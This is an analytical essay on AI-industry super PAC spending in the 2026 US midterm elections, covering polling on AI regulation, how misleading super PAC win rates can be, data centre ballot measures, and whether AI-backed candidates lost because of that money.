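The memo is poor evidence that donations made Jeffries cautious. A language model wrote it, nobody has shown that he read it, and his public remarks that autumn were not timid. He told ABC in September that Congress needed to start acting "urgently", and he later dismissed Trump's voluntary safety agreement with AI companies as "entirely unenforceable". The memo's advice to hold hearings was not especially friendly to the industry, because Casar had demanded hearings himself in August. The memo's remark about donations is still embarrassing, because it reflects the calculation Casar fears Democrats will make.

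## How did AI-backed candidates fare in November, and did voters care?

Casar told Democrats that voters would reward them for refusing AI money. Polls taken before the election partly supported that claim. They found that most Americans wanted rules for AI, but the best-known surveys did not measure whether a candidate's donors would change anyone's vote.

### What the polls asked

In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults thought the government should prioritise "rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI then developed more slowly, Common Dreams reported. That is a strong result because Gallup's question included a drawback, and people more readily tell pollsters they want something when it seems to have none. It also fits Casar's statement that more than three-quarters of Americans want sensible rules.

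But Gallup's question did not specify who should write the rules or how strict they should be, so LTF could claim the support of the same majority. After the New York primary, Josh Vlasto told Axios that LTF too wanted "strong and smart guardrails". A voter could agree with both Gallup's statement and Vlasto's and still not object to LTF's money.

Advocacy groups sponsored some of the other polls. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, found in March 2026 that 76% of respondents were concerned about AI tools enabling unprecedented government surveillance. In June, 73% of working-class voters polled for the progressive group Working Families Power worried about AI causing job losses, and 62% feared it would affect them or people close to them. The sponsors probably did not distort the results much, because more than 75% of respondents in a September CNN poll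 also had fears and concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

The October poll comparing AI money with AIPAC's comes closest to Casar's claim. But respondents learn from a question about AI money that it exists, whereas most of the ads it paid for did not mention AI.

Voters also have less opportunity to punish a donor in a general election than in a primary. A Democratic voter who disliked Rep. Ritchie Torres's backers could choose another Democrat in the June primary, but by November the main alternative was a Republican. Few people would switch parties over who paid for an advertisement, so a candidate could win easily in November even if many supporters disliked the donor.

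### Retreat to safe seats

The AI networks mostly avoided the contests that would decide control of Congress. Sledge compared their FEC filings with independent race ratings in late October and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two main networks had spent about $59 million by then, so 5% would be roughly $3 million.

LTF spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Wired's reporting cited by Stan.

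Rick Claypool, a research director at the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That may explain why they became more cautious, but LTF also had reason to hold back because it wanted allies in both parties. Democrats looked likely to win the House, and spending millions of dollars against them in swing seats could have antagonized the next majority.

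According to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans.

Rouhandeh counted only groups that promote the AI industry and found that they spent $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats. White found the opposite pattern, but that does not show that the industry preferred Democrats. White's method assigns money to the party it helps, and an attack on one Democrat in a primary helps other Democrats. LTF and Public First spent around $23 million fighting over Alex Bores in the New York primary, and both sides' spending appears to count as help for Democrats.

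### Who won the close races?

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Among candidates in competitive general election races, the AI industry spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%. Two of LTF's super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

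Other counts of the AI money behind Graham range from nearly $4.1 million to $4.5 million, probably because they cover different groups or dates. Some of the money helped her win her primary run-off, so LTF spent less than $4.8 million against Andrews. Rouhandeh thought the industry spent so much because it was desperate to keep its allies, not because of any special record on AI.

The table below shows the AI money in several close races. The amounts and results come from Sataua's tally for Fortune and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group focused on AI and is outside both main networks.

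| Race | AI group | Candidate it helped | Amount | Result for that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | LTF | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | LTF | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | LTF | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000, in her primary | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (Democrat), by opposing Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
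| Florida, 25th District | LTF | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat), by opposing Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000, in his primary | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Won |
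| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (Republican) | $810,000 | Lost |

All three Democrats in the table won, and all the Republicans except Ricketts lost. It made little difference which AI group had helped them. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported, but its candidates in Florida and Alabama lost too. In Florida, the Democrat LTF supported beat the Republican Public First supported, even though Public First spent more than three times as much.

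Alliance for a Better Future also spent smaller sums on losing candidates in Iowa and Kansas. Its advertisement for Sen. Roger Marshall of Kansas was unusual because it openly promoted AI. It warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate the technology for their own benefit. Marshall lost to a Democrat, Adam Hamilton, but the group had spent only $81,000, too little to judge whether a pro-AI message can work.

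White also counted AI and crypto money together. The side these super PACs supported lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

Those dollar totals depend heavily on Ohio, where the crypto industry spent more than $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown. Without Ohio, the losing total falls below $11 million, less than the winning side received. The AI groups did badly in close races, but most of the $74.7 million came from the crypto industry's failed campaign against Brown.

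### How a win rate misleads

Fairshake claims a success rate of 92%, close to the 91% in White's count. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Fairshake backed the favourite in 80% of the races in her count. If it had picked sides in the other 20% by coin toss, it would still have expected to win about 90% overall. It won 56% of those competitive races, only slightly better than chance. Its 92% win rate therefore mainly reflects how often it chose races that were already nearly decided.

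A super PAC can improve its win rate cheaply. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 on each of 26 House and Senate seats. The total, around $4 million, was a small fraction of what the industry spent in Ohio, but each seat counts as much as Ohio in a win rate. White described this strategy in *Issue 111* (2026), before the vote, when Fairshake had endorsed 32 House members.

On election night, White's *Election results* page covered 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs had spent money in the primaries. They had achieved their goal in 80 of those seats (91%), but only 72% of their $133.8 million had gone to the winning side, because they had lost more often where they spent the most.

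In *Trump's endorsees won 96% of their primaries in 2026*, Conroy and Yang found that President Trump's endorsement record was also inflated. He boasted about his endorsements throughout the year, but some of his candidates lost high-profile races that mattered more, particularly for governor.

### Leading the Future's record

LTF's record has the same weakness. The comparison with Fairshake is reasonable because the AI and crypto industries often backed the same candidates. The Republican arms of LTF and Fairshake spent in 15 of the same races and supported the same candidate in each, according to Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*.

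Many of LTF's wins came in seats where its candidate was never in danger. It had endorsed Ritchie Torres in New York and Josh Gottheimer in New Jersey, both in solidly Democratic districts. Torres received $2.8 million from crypto and AI super PACs, but only $5,000 for the general election. In a Massachusetts House primary, Think Big spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh, who was ahead by 15 to 20 points.

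LTF had lost only one of 26 primaries by the summer, but of the four LTF-backed candidates in the table's close general elections, only Moskowitz won. Four races are too few for a reliable win rate, and LTF's money for Buckhout had gone into her primary, which she won. Still, the contrast between primaries and general elections is similar to Fairshake's.

LTF's record also looks weaker when measured by dollars spent. It spent about $29 million promoting candidates, not counting its attacks on Bores. At least $7.3 million of that, or a quarter, supported four candidates who lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his primary in Illinois. If these were its only losses in the 50 congressional races it entered, LTF could still claim a win rate above 90%.

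An ordinary tally would also count Bores's defeat as a success for LTF, even though the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same state AI law.

### What LTF said about its results

In March, three Republicans that LTF supported won their primaries, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, and LTF said it was "proud to back three successful candidates". Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that all three seats were so Republican that the winners were almost certain to reach Congress.

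The primary winner in North Carolina was almost certainly Buckhout, because the $509,000 LTF spent on her primary fits the amounts Axios gave. She lost in November by about three points.

Later that spring, LTF claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, although it had won only one of its two races in Illinois. Its co-leader Zac Moffatt told Fox News that this "recent success" had allowed the network to expand and support more "pro-innovation candidates". Flint, who benefited from the new spending, lost in Montana even though Trump had also endorsed him.

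Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more pessimistic. In October he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. LTF had won nearly all its primaries by then, so he was presumably judging the money by something other than its win rate. He most likely meant public opinion, since LTF had become an embarrassment to his company and most Americans were worried about AI. He spoke before the election, so his remark is not evidence about the November results.

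### Did a Democratic swing decide these races?

A national swing to the Democrats is the simplest explanation for the losses. All nine of the defeated candidates White lists were Republicans. Some of them, such as Ken Paxton in Texas and Rep. Bryan Steil in Wisconsin, had help from the crypto industry but, according to White, no AI money, so AI money cannot have caused their defeats.

The swing also surprised forecasters. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, wrote that the country was a little more than four points more Democratic than the public polls had suggested. White classified a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and those ratings rely partly on polls. If the polls underestimated Democrats everywhere, some of the Republicans in apparently even races were well behind, and LTF's poor record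 in those races was partly bad luck.

Other rich Republican donors also failed. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reported that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas, while the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. But a proposed wealth tax in California was behind the day after the election. Voters who simply wanted to punish billionaires would probably have supported it, so a general revolt against the rich does not explain the results very well.

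Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living are obvious possible causes of the swing, but anger over AI could also have contributed. AI might therefore have affected even a race that followed the national pattern.

### Did data centres help Democrats win?

Voters mostly opposed data centres when they could vote on them directly. Stan reported that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) later reported that 44 of 47 measures had passed and that 77% of voters had supported restrictions. More Perfect Union, a progressive news outlet, published the article, and its opening gives a slightly different count because officials had not finished counting every measure.

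The margins were wide, but the measures were local and only 265,967 people voted on them, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure. Of the 47 measures, 21 were in Ohio. Communities usually hold such a vote because someone wants to build a data centre there or residents fear one will be built. The 77% is therefore not a national figure, though it is close to Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans would oppose a data centre in their own area.

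Opposition to data centres also featured in bigger races. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against them, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) treated the candidates' victories and the ballot measures as part of the same revolt against technology companies. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) pointed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District.

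Democratic campaigns and their allies thought the issue would help them. They spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That is nearly twice the AI super PACs' total spending on congressional races. Trump sharpened the contrast between the parties in August, when he wrote that communities should oppose data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor".

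Newsweek tried to measure the effect by scoring every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, and concluded that support for AI had been a liability.

The 87% means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If, say, 85% of the House Republicans in vulnerable seats were boosters, we would expect about 13 of any 15 who lost to be boosters even if no voter cared about AI. Newsweek found that Republicans in Congress leaned towards the booster side on data centres on average, so a high share of boosters among the losers is unsurprising.

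The Senate half of the analysis is even weaker. Newsweek described two of five defeated Republican senators as 60%, which is correct only if Graham is also counted. Newsweek included her because of the AI money she received, not her score.

Even in a better study, data centres would be hard to separate from the cost of living, because Democrats deliberately linked the two issues. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption". He said voters saw companies getting tax breaks to build data centres while their own electricity bills rose. Sherrod Brown made a similar argument in Ohio, accusing his opponent, Sen. Jon Husted, of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop data centres from raising household electricity bills, but it did not pass.

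Researchers could learn more by comparing districts that had a data centre dispute with similar districts that did not. If Democrats gained more in the districts with disputes, anger over data centres would be a convincing partial explanation. New Jersey's 2nd District alone cannot show this, because Democrats also won unexpectedly in many other places.

### Were the losers weak candidates?

Some Republicans may have lost because they were poorly suited to their seats. Six days before the election, Conroy and Yang warned that some of Trump's chosen nominees could lose important races for the party. A candidate who appeals to Republican primary voters can put off the swing voters who decide a general election. LTF was particularly exposed to this risk because it supported many candidates in Republican primaries.

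But not all of LTF's losing candidates clearly fit that description, and strong Republicans lost too. Susan Collins lost to Troy Jackson after holding her Senate seat in Maine for decades, so weak nominees probably explain only part of the result.

The centrist group Third Way looked at the winners instead, and argued in *Moderates Made Democratic Majorities* that mainstream and moderate Democrats had done better than expected and had won seats that were moving away from the party. That conclusion supports Third Way's own goal of getting Democrats to choose moderates. But Abdul El-Sayed, who ran well to the left, also won a competitive Senate race in Michigan. Moderates may have had an advantage on average, but Democrats evidently did not have to be moderate to win in a year like this.

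### Did voters punish AI money itself?

South Carolina offers the best evidence that AI money can hurt a candidate in a general election. Graham received more AI money than any other candidate in the general election, and she lost a seat that few people had expected Republicans to lose. Andrews's advertisements called her "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as a puppet of Trump who cared more about data centres than living costs. Sataua wrote that Andrews used the AI spending against Graham.

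However, Andrews attacked Graham's policy and her donors together. The nickname implied that Graham wanted more data centres, and a voter could have objected to that without knowing that LTF had spent anything. Graham lost by 4.4 points, close to the amount by which the polls had underestimated Democrats nationally, so she might have lost even without the nickname or the money.

*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article from In These Times, goes further and argues that technology companies' spending worked against them. This is a stronger claim than saying the spending failed, because it means the candidates would have done better without the money, which a list of losing candidates cannot show.

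Torres, Gottheimer and Moskowitz all accepted LTF's help and won, which makes it harder to believe that AI money is as damaging as Casar suggested. Torres and Gottheimer were too safe to be a good test, but Moskowitz was in a close race, where one might have expected the money to hurt him.

His race was still an imperfect test. Public First supported his opponent, so voters in Florida's 25th District who objected to all AI money could not show it by voting for either man. Those who objected only to LTF could have voted for Singer, but for Democrats that meant helping to elect a Republican in an election that decided control of Congress.
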